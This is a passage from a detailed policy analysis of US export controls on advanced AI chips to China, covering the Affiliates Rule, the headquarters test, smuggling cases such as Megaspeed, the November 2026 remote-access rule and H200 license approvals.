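Law firms warned clients about the work this would involve. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adopts 50% ‘Affiliates’ Rule Across Entity List* described the duty to investigate customers' ownership as "eye-popping". Fenwick's *BIS Suspends the Affiliates Rule, Lifting Restrictions on Restricted Party Affiliates* (2025) noted that the rule took effect immediately, which was difficult for businesses without ready access to ownership data. BIS acknowledged that researching ownership could take longer than checking a list of names, especially when the listed owner was a private company. The government's free search tool for restricted companies would no longer show every buyer that required a license.

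BIS argued that the rule was worth this burden. Listed companies could set up new foreign companies faster than BIS could list them, and BIS kept having to publish new rules to add their affiliates. The Treasury Department had long used the same 50 percent test for its sanctions, so exporters should already have had procedures for checking ownership. Some data companies already sold the necessary research.

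The comparison with the Treasury is fair on methods, but the companies on the Entity List are often not the ones under Treasury sanctions, so exporters and data companies would have had to trace many new ownership structures. Koren and Spicher cite an estimate that the rule added about 20,000 companies in China alone, roughly thirty times the 625 Chinese entities that the first Trump administration and the Biden administration had added by April 2024.

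BIS still expected only 245 more license applications a year across all countries. This may be realistic if most of the affiliates buy few American goods, or if sellers would rather drop a customer than apply. If sellers do drop customers, the figure leaves out much of the rule's cost, because a lost sale produces no application. BIS also estimated that the paperwork for each application would take about half an hour, which seems low for a seller who has to document a failed search for a private company's owners.

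### Suspended, with an automatic return

The Affiliates Rule had been in force for only six weeks when the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended it for a year in November 2025 under a trade deal with China. Egan, Fisch and colleagues note in *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* that the suspension also covers affiliates of listed companies from other countries, although only China was party to the deal. In November 2026 BIS extended the suspension through January 10, 2027, without responding to the public comments on the rule. The restrictions will return after that date unless BIS acts again.

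For now, the Entity List again covers only the companies and addresses on it. Fenwick advises exporters to keep treating an affiliate of a listed company as a warning sign. A seller who knows that a subsidiary will pass goods on to its listed parent still needs a license.

The automatic return gives sellers a reason to keep checking ownership, particularly if they are signing multi-year contracts. It also gives listed companies plenty of time to reduce their stakes to 49 percent or move them to unlisted owners.

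### The headquarters test

For advanced chips, BIS had already covered subsidiaries with a headquarters test it issued in October 2023. The test, in force since that November, requires a license to supply these chips anywhere outside the United States to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS doesn't have to name the buyer or show that it has done anything wrong, and the requirement covers a new subsidiary from the day it opens. Crowell & Moring, a law firm, calls the test an "entity-based" control, but it also applies only to certain items, as a technology control does.

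The headquarters requirement was in doubt for a year because of the AI Diffusion Rule. In January 2025, that rule moved the requirement for the most powerful chips into its new worldwide license requirement. When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, sellers could not tell whether it had dropped the headquarters requirement too. If it had, they could have sold the chips without a license to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia. On May 12, 2026, the Government Accountability Office decided that the announcement itself counted as a rule and could not formally take effect until BIS submitted it to Congress (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026, *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*).

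On May 31, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the headquarters requirement still applied because it was older than the AI Diffusion Rule. In June, its *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) added that the requirement covered computers and other products containing the most powerful chips. The guidance allowed "bona fide" data center operators, a term it did not define, to keep using and servicing their existing chips until further notice. The November 2026 rule on remote access restated the headquarters requirement as current law, and BIS used the same test in that rule to decide which companies to restrict from using foreign data centers.

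The headquarters test is simpler than the Affiliates Rule but can still be hard to apply. Hogan Lovells' *US intensifies export control restrictions on semiconductor and supercomputing activities* pointed out that the 2023 rules did not define "headquartered in". A private equity fund may have partners in several countries, and some Chinese businesses use contracts instead of shares to give a foreign company control. Rosenbaum and Levitt advise sellers to investigate their customers' headquarters and corporate structure.

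A Chinese minority investor is not normally a parent company. If two listed Chinese shareholders hold 30 and 25 percent of a Singapore company and neither counts as its parent, the company might pass the headquarters test even though the Affiliates Rule would cover it.

### What each rule would catch

The table applies the three rules to the cases above. The Affiliates Rule column assumes that the rule is in force.

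| Case | Listing by name alone | Affiliates Rule | Headquarters test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspur's subsidiaries before March 2025 | Missed | Caught if listed companies own at least half | Caught for advanced chips |
| Malaysian sales office of a listed Chinese company | Usually missed | Caught | Caught for advanced chips |
| Honor after the sale | Missed | Missed, unless its new owners are listed | Caught for advanced chips |
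| Unlisted factories linked to Huawei | Missed | Caught if listed companies own at least half | Caught for advanced chips, but not for chipmaking equipment |
| Tenco under a new name | Covered, but hard for sellers to find | No change | Missed, because it sought other electronics |
| The military university's CAD center | Covered, but Cadence staff hid the customer | No change | Missed, because the test does not cover chip-design tools |
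| Vietnamese server maker with listed shareholders at 30 and 25 percent | Missed | Caught | Missed, unless it has a Chinese parent or headquarters |

The Affiliates Rule might not have covered even the six Inspur companies. BIS called them subsidiaries but did not publish Inspur's stake in each, and a parent can control a publicly traded company with much less than half of its shares.

The Affiliates Rule would matter most for ordinary servers, components and software, which the headquarters test does not cover. For advanced chips, it would mainly make licenses harder to get. While the rule is suspended, an unlisted Chinese subsidiary can seek H200-class chips under case-by-case review even if its parent's entry carries a presumption of denial. If the rule returns, the parent's stricter policy will apply to the subsidiary.

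None of the three rules covers Aivres, Inspur Group's subsidiary in California. BIS cannot put a US company on the Entity List, the Affiliates Rule applies only to foreign companies, and the headquarters test applies only outside the United States. According to Asia Times, *The New York Times* found that Aivres had shipped at least $5.6 billion worth of advanced technology to Southeast Asia in the nearly two years to February 2026. More than $3 billion of this was computers with Blackwell chips, Nvidia's most advanced, and Chinese customers such as ByteDance and Alibaba ultimately used the servers.

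Aivres still has to follow the same export rules as any American seller, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*. But one of its buyers, the Indonesian telecommunications company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, was neither on the Entity List nor headquartered in China, so a seller who checked only the buyer's name and nationality would have found no reason to stop the sale.

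## Smuggled chips and computing rented in third countries

A Chinese AI startup gained access over a network to about 2,300 of the Blackwell chips that Indosat bought, while the chips stayed in Indonesia. At the time, US rules generally did not require a license for that. Other chips are sent to China, which is illegal without the required license. The US government therefore had to catch smugglers under its existing rules and decide whether Chinese companies should be free to rent chips that stayed abroad.

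### How many chips smugglers move

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research group, estimated in June 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Its median estimate was 140,000. The range is wide because the researchers had to rely largely on press accounts of particular deals and sellers, and make assumptions about how much smuggling went unnoticed.

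If all 140,000 chips had been as powerful as an H100, their combined total processing performance (TPP) would have been about 2.2 billion. Analysts expected Nvidia to sell about a million H20s to China legally that year, with a combined TPP of about 2.4 billion. Smuggling may have brought in nearly as much processing power as Nvidia's legal sales of its main chip for China.

In July 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, based on sales contracts, company filings and interviews, that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China in the three months after the US government restricted the H20. Sellers were asking about $490,000 for a server with eight B200 chips, or roughly $61,000 a chip. At that price, $1 billion would have bought about 16,000 chips.

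### The prosecutions

Recent criminal cases range from a few hundred older chips to billions of dollars' worth of servers. In November 2025, federal prosecutors in Florida charged four people over shipments through Malaysia and Thailand. They said the group had sent China 400 A100s, which together have about the processing power of 126 H100s. A month later, the Justice Department announced that the Houston company Hao Global and its owner had pleaded guilty over exporting or trying to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s.

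The largest case began in March 2026, when the department charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a cofounder of the American server maker Super Micro, and two other people. Prosecutors said a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that the defendants conspired to send many of them to China. If the charges are true, the bottom of CNAS's range looks too low.

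Prosecutors describe broadly the same method in these cases. A company that raises no suspicion orders the hardware and lies about who will use it or where it will go, and someone then ships it on. As with Sophgo's orders from TSMC, the controls fail unless the seller or an official discovers the lie.

### Megaspeed

On December 8, 2026, the Justice Department linked the Super Micro case to Megaspeed, the Singapore company that BIS had put on the Entity List two weeks earlier. Oreskovic's *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (2026) reports that the new indictment appears to be the first time US law enforcement has officially linked Megaspeed to smuggling. The indictment charges Liaw, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang and a Chinese national, Shuwei "Sam" Shao. Prosecutors allege that Shao financed the purchase of servers for Megaspeed and its customers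 and coordinated their shipment to China. PBS News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026) describes Shao as an electronics executive who worked on Megaspeed's behalf. Megaspeed is not a defendant, and the charges do not accuse Nvidia of direct involvement.

The sums in press reports vary because they measure different things. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) cites *The Wall Street Journal* as reporting that Megaspeed bought more than $4 billion of Nvidia chips and arranged nearly $12 billion in orders meant for Chinese companies. It also cites a Politico report that Megaspeed's subsidiaries were accused of helping to funnel hundreds of thousands of processors into China. At $30,000 to $40,000 a chip, $4 billion buys only about 100,000 to 130,000 chips, so that accusation is plausible only if it includes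 the larger set of orders.

*The New York Times* reported that Megaspeed executives had been in contact with China's main spy agency, according to *Jensen Huang Faces Two New Bombshells as Nvidia Scrutiny Grows* (Gooding, 2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November after acknowledging an affair with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive who some US officials believe had ties to Chinese intelligence. Nvidia has since reinstated him. He told a Senate committee that diversion was hard for Nvidia to control because it probably happened at the level of a "customer's customer's customer".

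| Claim about Megaspeed | Where it comes from | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025 | Nvidia | Established |
| BIS listed it over a significant risk of diversion | The Entity List | Established, but BIS has not published its evidence |
| It bought more than $4 billion worth of Nvidia chips | *The Wall Street Journal* | Press report |
| Servers bought for it and its customers went to China | The indictment of December 8 | Alleged; Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing |
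| Some of its customers had ties to the Chinese military | The US attorney in Manhattan | Alleged |
| Its executives were in contact with a Chinese spy agency | US intelligence sources, in *The New York Times* | Press report |

McQue (2026) reports in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* that Megaspeed is also suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to its chips. If it did only that, it may well have stayed within the rules of the time. Much of the case therefore depends on where the servers physically are.

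### What BIS has to enforce the rules with

BIS has roughly 600 employees to cover every kind of dual-use good, from machine tools to AI servers. Congress gave it about $191 million for fiscal year 2024 and about $235 million for 2026. The 2026 budget is less than a tenth of the value of the servers in the Super Micro case.

BIS can verify a foreign buyer's claims through an end-use check, in which an official visits to see whether the goods are there and how the buyer is using them. BIS makes somewhat more than a thousand checks a year across all countries and products. CNAS noted in 2025 that one BIS export control officer was responsible for both Southeast Asia and Australia.

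In China, American officials need the Commerce Ministry's cooperation to check on a buyer. Since October 2022, BIS has put pressure on governments that delay these checks. If a government prevents a check for 60 days, BIS can put the buyer on its Unverified List, which makes American goods harder to obtain. After another 60 days, it can start the process of adding the buyer to the Entity List.

A check also shows only where the servers are on the day of the visit. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require advanced chips to include a way to verify their location, and would require sellers to tell BIS if they learned that chips had been diverted. Nvidia opposes building back doors or kill switches into its chips, but in December 2025 it said it had developed optional software that lets data centers track their chips. Location checks could make smuggling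 much riskier, but they would do little about renting, since rented chips remain where their owners said they would be.

### Why renting needed no license

A Chinese engineer who rents a chip in Malaysia sends data to it and gets results back, but never receives the chip. BIS concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to the EAR, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

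The headquarters test covers sales of chips to Chinese-owned companies but does not cover renting, so a Malaysian-owned data center could buy the chips and rent them to a customer in Shanghai. BIS warned in May 2025 that a seller might need a license if it knew a data center would train AI models for a Chinese company for use in weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. This limit was narrow, and sellers would rarely know enough about a data center's plans for it to apply.

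BIS had reason to treat computing as a service in its 2009 opinion, because few people then could have done much harm with a rented server. By the 2020s, Chinese developers could rent enough computing power to train advanced AI models that they could not have trained on the chips BIS allowed into China.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration tried to deal with both smuggling and renting by limiting how many chips each country could have. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, required a license for the most powerful chips worldwide and in effect sorted countries into three tiers:

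| Tier | Countries | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States and 18 partners, including Japan, Taiwan, South Korea, Britain and Germany | Few limits on companies based there, if they certified that they would follow certain conditions |
| 2 | Most other countries, including India, Singapore, Malaysia, Brazil and Poland | A combined limit of 790 million TPP per country for 2025 to 2027, with exceptions for small orders and approved data centers |
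| 3 | China, Macau, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo | Presumption of denial |

The limit for a second-tier country was equal to about 50,000 H100s:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 49,900

Purchases of up to about 1,700 H100s a year per buyer did not count against a country's limit. According to JD Supra, sellers using this exception had to notify BIS before any shipment of 3.2 million TPP or more, equal to about 200 H100s. Approved data center companies could far exceed the country limits if they met security standards. Those based in first-tier countries could also operate in many second-tier countries under a single approval, but could put no more than 7 percent of their AI computing power in any one of them.

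The rule also partly covered renting. For certain sales, buyers in first-tier countries had to promise not to transfer the chips outside those countries. Hogan Lovells notes that this promise also covered offering computing power over a network. If the order exceeded 253 million TPP, about 16,000 H100s, BIS had to receive the promise before the first shipment.

The country limits would have restricted renting even where BIS knew nothing about the customers, because Chinese companies can't rent chips that a country does not have. But the limits would have applied to legitimate buyers, such as a hospital in Warsaw, as well as to front companies in places like Kuala Lumpur. Only 10 of the European Union's 27 members were in the first tier. Nvidia and other American suppliers warned that countries under the limits would turn to Chinese products.

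The Bureau of Industry and Security had given exporters 120 days, until May 15, 2025, to comply with most of the rule. Two days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, saying it would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The complaint about allies was fair, but the administration had no replacement ready. For the next eighteen months, no general rule stopped Chinese companies from renting American chips abroad.

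Part of that delay was political. According to Inquisitr, Axios reported that Commerce had held back limits on renting computing power for a year, although Trump had approved action three times. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly worried about trade tensions with China. BIS released the rule on remote access four days after Huang's resignation.

### The rule of November 19, 2026

The new rule limits the customers a data center may serve. Exporters need a license to supply advanced chips, or computers containing them, if they know the chips will go to a data center that gives Chinese companies access to a "significant volume" of computing power. It applies to data centers in every foreign country. The headquarters test determines which customers count. BIS will review applications case by case. (The rule's text says "super intelligence" where most people would say artificial intelligence,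 because an executive order now calls for that term.)

Under the regulations, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly likely, and BIS can infer that awareness when a seller deliberately avoids the facts. A seller therefore can't avoid the requirement by not asking who a data center's customers are. BIS also expects data centers and exporters to look into direct and indirect Chinese ownership of their customers.

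A volume of computing power is significant if it exceeds 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, the sum of the TPP of all the chips involved. Morrison Foerster explains that the threshold applies to a single data center or to several "linked" ones, meaning data centers networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. Suppose a Thai operator rents a company in Hangzhou 400 H100s at each of two sites. If the sites are linked, the operator is over the threshold:

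2 × 400 × 15,824 = 12,659,200

If they are not linked, each provides only about 6.3 million TPP and stays below it.

BIS left in place its old opinion that renting out computing power is not an export, and relied instead on US controls that also cover a change in how someone uses a chip abroad. If the Thai operator loses a German customer and gives all 800 linked chips to the Hangzhou company, it now needs a license, even though no chip has moved. It needs one even if it took no part in the original export.

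Data centers that were already providing this much computing power to Chinese companies have until February 17, 2027, 90 days after November 19, to get a license. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". The Indonesian rental described above would need a license because its 2,300 Blackwell chips have a combined TPP of at least 82 million, about seven times the threshold.

The license requirement does not cover commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that users see. BIS reasoned that these do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption could matter greatly to a company like ByteDance, whose apps depend on recommendations. It will be hard to police, because a company can use the same chips to rank videos and train a language model on the same day.

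The second main part of the rule targets smuggling. Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data center serves. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Sales to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States do not need this license if the supplier reports them. Stan says the reports are monthly. Indosat, which needed no license under the old rules, would need one now.

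### What 12 million TPP buys

Nvidia's published speeds give the following numbers of chips:

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2,404 |
| H100 or H200 | 15,824 | 759 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| B300, in Nvidia's GB300 racks | 60,000 | 201 |

Each GB300 rack holds 72 chips, so two racks are below the threshold and three are above it. H20s are below the performance thresholds for advanced chips, so the rule does not cover a data center that contains only H20s.

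This is a small amount of computing power by the standards of leading AI companies, which train their models on many thousands of chips, but it is enough for serious work. DeepSeek reported that the main training of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.788 million hours of processor time on the H800, the version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, with slower connections between chips. The same work would take about five months on 758 H800s. A Chinese company could also rent chips in several unconnected data centers. Training one very large model that way would be difficult, but using a finished model to answer users' questions would be easy.

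### The case for the rule

Without a limit on renting, the ban on shipping chips to China mainly raised the price of computing for Chinese companies and moved it offshore. BIS calls the new control a "logical extension" of the headquarters test, since it would be odd to stop a Chinese company from buying a thousand H100s in Malaysia but let it rent the same machines there. BIS also argues that this amount of computing power can help develop weapons or support cyber-espionage.

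The rule is much narrower than the AI Diffusion Rule. It doesn't limit how many chips a data center in Poland can buy if the data center has no large Chinese customers. Because the rule depends on where the customer is headquartered, a Chinese company can't avoid it by renting computing in a country that BIS considers low-risk instead of in Malaysia.

The best argument for allowing some renting is that the chips stay where others can control them. The operator knows how much computing power each customer uses and can cut them off. A smuggled chip in China may run for years with no foreign oversight. If Chinese companies replace rented chips with smuggled ones, the United States could know less about what they are doing. But smugglers would find it hard to replace rented computing on a very large scale, because the newest servers are bulky and need specialized cooling and servicing. The rule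 is therefore likely to reduce the computing power available to Chinese developers, though by less than the amount they stop renting.

### What operators and governments can object to

Operators made long-term investments while BIS, in its published opinions, treated renting as outside the rules. The new rule contains statements about the legality of earlier data center deployments for Chinese companies, and the law firm Morrison Foerster calls those statements "significant but contestable". If BIS starts treating some of those deployments as violations, operators could face penalties for business they had good reason to think was legal. The firm suggests that companies comment on the threshold and on how BIS adds up linked data centers. It also advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing that serves Chinese companies from the rest.

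Complying will be expensive, particularly for smaller operators. They have to find out who ultimately owns each large customer, even though they might deal only with a broker. They also cannot rely on the de minimis rule, which exempts foreign products with a small share of American parts. Goods already on their way when the new rule took effect received only a conditional grace period of 30 days.

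The governments of the five countries could fairly complain that the rule favors American companies. Amazon can bring advanced chips into its data centers in Malaysia without the new license, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one. Singapore charged three men with fraud in February 2025 over servers that may have contained Nvidia chips, and Malaysia began requiring permits for exports and transshipment of American AI chips that July. Both governments can say they were acting against smuggling before the United States restricted them. BIS has also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower status in the export control system. The threat may encourage enforcement, but it could also make officials less willing to report problems.

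### The bills in Congress

The rule limits a service by controlling chips, and this indirect approach could be open to challenge. BIS relied on its existing authority under ECRA for the rule, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, would give BIS clear power to control remote access itself.

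Such a law would also make the policy harder to reverse, because a later administration could not repeal it without Congress. Any bill that does not become law before this Congress ends in early January 2027 has to start again in the next one.

### How to tell whether it is working

The first useful evidence should come around February 17, 2027. If operators that openly serve large Chinese customers have neither applied for licenses nor ended those contracts by then, they probably expect BIS not to act. Rental prices could reveal more, because if Chinese companies are leaving, operators in places like Johor, the Malaysian state with many of the region's data centers, should have spare capacity and have to cut prices relative to similar data centers elsewhere.

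Black-market prices in China would show whether smuggling is replacing renting. A sharp rise in the price of a B300 server in Shenzhen would suggest that demand has shifted to smuggled servers and that smugglers can't keep up. If prices stay flat while Chinese developers keep releasing models that need large amounts of advanced computing, the developers are probably still getting the chips somewhere. Nvidia's sales by country are a weaker guide because they often reflect where a customer is headquartered or billed, not where the servers end up.

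BIS's licensing decisions matter just as much. A case-by-case policy lets it refuse nearly every Chinese rental or approve nearly all with conditions, and it does not normally publish individual license decisions.

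## Deciding which sales to license

Much of what outsiders know about BIS's license decisions comes from Congress. ECRA requires the Commerce Department to give license records to the leaders of the responsible committees when they ask, as the Office of Rep. Gregory Meeks notes. In October 2021, a House committee released records showing that BIS had approved more than $100 billion in sales to Huawei and SMIC in less than six months, although it had restricted both companies by name. Records released in November 2026 showed that the US had approved sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to Chinese companies over six months, according to Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026).

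### From application to decision

An exporter applies online, naming the goods, their value and everyone involved in the sale. Executive Order 12981, which President Clinton signed in 1995, sets the timetable. BIS has nine days to send the application to the Departments of Defense, State and Energy, and each has 30 days to recommend approval or denial. A department that misses the deadline counts as having no objection.

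If the departments disagree, the application goes to the Operating Committee. Its chair, a Commerce official, hears the other departments and then decides without a vote. A department that objects has five days to appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, where assistant secretaries decide by majority vote. Further appeals follow the same route as disputes over the Entity List, up to the President. The process should take no more than 90 days, not counting pauses such as time spent waiting for the exporter to send BIS information.

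Commerce has more power over licenses than over additions to the Entity List, which need a majority vote from the start. The Operating Committee's chair can approve a sale that Defense, State and Energy all oppose. The approval stands unless a Senate-confirmed official from one of those departments appeals. Defense might appeal the approval of a large shipment of AI chips, but probably not of every doubtful order for parts.

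If BIS intends to refuse a license, it tells the exporter, who has 20 days to respond. An approved license usually lasts four years and often carries conditions. BIS can revoke it without notice.

A presumption of denial works partly by discouraging applications. When BIS moved H200-class chips to case-by-case review in January 2026, it predicted about 100 more applications a year, because companies are more likely to apply when they have a better chance of approval. A strict policy can therefore have a high approval rate, since sellers with weak cases may never apply.

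Under case-by-case review, one administration may approve a sale that another would refuse. BIS can also take a long time to decide. In August 2025, Reuters reported that thousands of license applications were stalled at BIS. A seller can lose a customer to a delay as easily as to a refusal, but denial statistics don't include delays.

### Licenses to supply Huawei and SMIC

The 2021 records cover November 9, 2020 to April 20, 2021, which includes the end of the first Trump administration and the start of the Biden administration.

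| | Huawei | SMIC |
|---|---|---|
| Licenses approved | 113 | 188 |
| Value approved | $61 billion | Nearly $42 billion |
| Share of applications approved | 69 percent | More than 90 percent |
| Sales with a good chance of approval | Goods for telecommunications below the 5G level | Goods not "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nanometers and below |

The technology cut-offs in the last row explain many of the approvals. They let American companies keep selling older technology while BIS tried to hold back Huawei's 5G business and SMIC's most advanced production. In November 2020, for example, Qualcomm received a license to sell 4G phone chips to Huawei.

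The cut-off for Huawei was fairly clear, because a phone chip either supports 5G or doesn't. The cut-off for SMIC was much weaker, because it did not cover machines that can also make older chips. In 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometer processor made by SMIC. Bloomberg later reported that SMIC had made the processor with machines from Applied Materials and Lam Research that it obtained before the October 2022 controls.

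The $103 billion total greatly overstates what the two companies received. The value on a license is the most the seller may ship, usually over four years, and sellers have good reason to ask for more than they expect to need. Several suppliers may also get licenses to compete for the same order. Commerce said at the time that companies use only about half of all licenses. SMIC's entire revenue in 2020 was about $3.9 billion, so it could hardly have bought $42 billion of goods in the next few years. Huawei is much larger, but it spent only about $11 billion on American components in 2018, before BIS listed it.

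In January 2021, days before leaving office, the Trump administration told Intel and other suppliers that it was revoking some licenses to sell to Huawei and intended to reject many pending applications. In early 2023 the Biden administration reportedly stopped approving most new licenses for Huawei, including those for 4G products. It revoked eight more licenses in 2024, including some held by Intel and Qualcomm. Huawei had just released a laptop with a new Intel processor for AI work, and Republicans in Congress had criticized the sale of the chip to Huawei.

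Huawei was on the Entity List throughout. Whether it could buy a particular Intel or Qualcomm chip depended on licenses that BIS granted and later revoked, mostly without publishing anything.

### The H20 and the 15 percent payment

Nvidia needed no license to sell the H20 to China until April 2025, when BIS sent the company a letter requiring one. The government told Nvidia it was concerned that the chips could end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Three months later, the Trump administration assured Nvidia that it could resume shipments, according to Becher in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. The chip had not changed, but the United States and China were by then in trade talks.

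BIS began issuing licenses in August, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met President Trump. The government would receive 15 percent of the revenue from sales in China of Nvidia's H20 and a similar AMD chip, the MI308. Trump said he had asked for 20 percent and Huang had bargained him down. Later that month Nvidia told investors that officials expected "15% or more" but had not published a regulation requiring it.

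The licenses led to very few sales, because Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the H20. Nvidia sold about $50 million worth in the quarter that ended in October 2025. Fifteen percent of that would be $7.5 million.

### The January 2026 rule

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China. He wrote on social media that 25 percent would go to the United States, according to ArcaMax. The H200's total processing performance (TPP) is almost seven times the H20's.

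Under the rule BIS issued in January, license applications for a chip get case-by-case review instead of a presumption of denial if the chip's total processing performance is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The 2023 thresholds did not include memory bandwidth.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Within both limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,824 | 4,800 | Yes |
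| AMD MI325X | About 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

BIS appears to have set the processing limit with the MI325X in mind, since that chip falls only about 0.4 percent below it.

A chip within both limits qualifies only if the seller also meets several conditions. One caps exports to China and Macau at 50 percent of what the seller has shipped to customers in the United States. BIS measures both amounts in TPP, counting American shipments of the product from its launch to the date of the application. Suppose a company has shipped 800,000 H200s to American customers:

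800,000 × 15,824 × 50% = 6,329,600,000 TPP

6,329,600,000 ÷ 15,824 = 400,000 H200s

Both amounts refer to the same product, so the cap is half the number of chips the company ships in the United States. If it ships another 100,000 there, it can export 50,000 more under a later application.

A chip designed only for China, as the H20 was, would have a cap of zero. But the cap applies to each product separately, so it doesn't limit the total computing power China can buy. Nvidia could export H200s up to one cap and H100s up to another, and AMD would have its own caps for its chips.

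The seller must also certify that the exports will not delay orders from American customers or use factory capacity needed for their chips. This requirement is meant to address the objection that every chip sold to China is one fewer for an American company. The certification will be hard to verify, because a company like Nvidia plans production far ahead and can usually argue that the capacity was available.

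Before export, an independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment. The laboratory must have no financial interest in the sale beyond its fee. A BIS press release, quoted in Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026), describes this as a check of performance and security, but the regulation requires the laboratory to confirm only technical specifications such as processing power and memory bandwidth. The test could expose a mislabeled Blackwell chip, but it cannot show who will use the chips in China.

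In deciding which sales to license, BIS relies on information from the seller and the customer. The seller must confirm that the chips are not for military or weapons use, describe the customer's physical security and explain how the customer will keep out prohibited users. If the customer rents out computing power, the seller must also list the intended users from China and seven other countries. Unless BIS agrees, the customer may not share the weights (learned numerical values) of models trained on the chips with anyone not named in the application.

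These conditions are detailed, but a Chinese cloud company can have thousands of customers and gain new ones every day. BIS says it will routinely check sellers' certifications, but its checks inside China depend on the Chinese government's cooperation.

The new policy applies only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. If Nvidia ships an H200 directly from Taiwan to Shanghai, the presumption of denial still applies, so the chips have to pass through the United States first. The presumption also remains for a Chinese company's data center in Malaysia, so Alibaba has a better chance of getting H200s in Hangzhou than in Kuala Lumpur, even though American officials could inspect them more easily in Kuala Lumpur.

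### Approved, shipped and admitted to China

From December 2025 through May 2026, companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and BIS approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). That is about 26 percent, though BIS had not necessarily refused the rest. The approvals covered chips from both Nvidia and AMD. The approved total was more than 17 times the 50,000 H100s that the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed a country such as India over three years, before exceptions.

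Reuters reports that the approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. That list doesn't restrict exports, and the January rule uses a separate definition of a military user, so the government can legally call Alibaba a Chinese military company and still license chips for it. But doing both is hard to reconcile with a licensing policy meant to keep the chips from military users, unless BIS has good evidence that Alibaba can keep its military and civilian work apart.

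Two press reports also raise doubts about how carefully BIS screened buyers. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals. *The New York Times* found that Commerce had cleared New Matrix, a Beijing company with an empty office, to assemble H200 servers, according to Times of AI's *NYT* (2026). New Matrix had ties to Wise Road, an investment firm on the Entity List. An empty office is a classic sign of a front company, and BIS could have discovered this one with a single visit if Chinese officials had allowed it.

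Kessler told Congress on July 14 that exports of the approved H200 chips to China had so far been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Chinese companies also needed Beijing's permission to import them. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that Beijing approved the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, in August. Most of the chips that the United States had licensed for each company had to stay outside mainland China. Hong Kong was an obvious place to keep them, since it is outside the mainland but US export rules treat it as part of China.

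By early November, about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, two people told Reuters (*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, AsiaOne, 2026). Several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000. On November 17 Nvidia said it had sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the Hopper family, which includes the H200, in the quarter that ended on October 25. It had since stopped shipping them and had no plans to resume, and it did not explain why (*Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, AsiaOne, 2026).

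The reported stockpile of 600,000 H200s seems too large for Nvidia's $2.4 billion in sales. At about $27,000 a chip, a price Reuters reported before deliveries began, $2.4 billion would buy roughly 89,000 H200s, while 600,000 would cost about $16 billion. Nvidia may not yet have counted some of the stored chips as sold, or the stockpile estimate may be too high. Either way, the number of chips in use in mainland China under these licenses was probably far below the 879,000 that BIS approved.

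### Can the government charge for a license?

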